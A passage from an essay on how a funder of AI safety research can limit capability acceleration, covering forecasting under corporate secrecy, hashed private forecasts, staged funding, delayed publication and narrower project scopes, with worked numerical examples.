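Secrecy is a harder problem because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs, so a question about uptake may resolve as "no" when the true answer is "yes". Forecasters who learned from those resolutions would come to consistently underestimate uptake. The funder could ask companies to tell a trusted third party, in confidence, which published methods they use. If that fails, marking a question as unknown is better than counting silence as a "no".

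A forecast can also draw attention to the use it warns about. *The WMDP Benchmark* raises the concern on its sheet that a test for reducing misuse might serve as a "roadmap" for it. A public note that an obscure safety method would make models 10 percent cheaper to train could have the same effect. To avoid this, the funder can keep the forecast private and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Anyone who later sees the document can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

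The timetable also has to change as AI systems take over more of the research. If rivals' AI agents would find a method within three months instead of 12, the grant brings it forward by less, and the expected acceleration falls from 1.5 days to 0.4. But a company's agents could test a new paper's method within days, and each calendar day of acceleration would contain more progress. A funder who reviews grants once a year would find out too late to act. Language models can update a forecast every week at little cost, but someone at the funder needs the authority to act on the update.

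### Choices other than refusal

Staged funding is useful when the main uncertainty is how much a method would speed up AI progress. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the method would make progress 0.5 percent faster and a 20 percent chance that it would make it 8 percent faster, which averages 2 percent. The funder first pays for a small stage that measures the method's effect on general performance. If the gain is large, the work stops and the result stays private. This reduces the expected acceleration from 1.5 days to 0.3, and the project still goes ahead four times out of five. The applicants have to agree to these terms in the first contract, because they will have little reason to keep quiet once they have an exciting result.

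Delaying publication shortens the head start that companies get. If rivals would take 12 months on average to find the method themselves, with the same chance of success every month, a six-month delay reduces the average head start to about seven months and the expected acceleration to 0.9 days. Safety researchers also have to wait, unless the team shares the work privately with the few people who need it most. Waiting lets the team decide later whether to publish, which it can't do once the method is on the internet.

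Sometimes a narrower project keeps most of the safety benefit. The faster software for Jiminy Cricket was a convenience, so a funder worried about it could have asked the team to release the games without it. The WMDP researchers removed sensitive information from their questions before publishing them. In other cases, a team might be able to release a test that detects a problem but withhold the training method that fixes it, although companies would then have to develop their own fix.

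Refusing a grant has less effect when other funders are interested. If there is a 70 percent chance that someone else would fund the same project without conditions, a refusal prevents only 30 percent of the expected acceleration, or about half a day. The staged contract would prevent 80 percent of the acceleration, provided the applicants complied.
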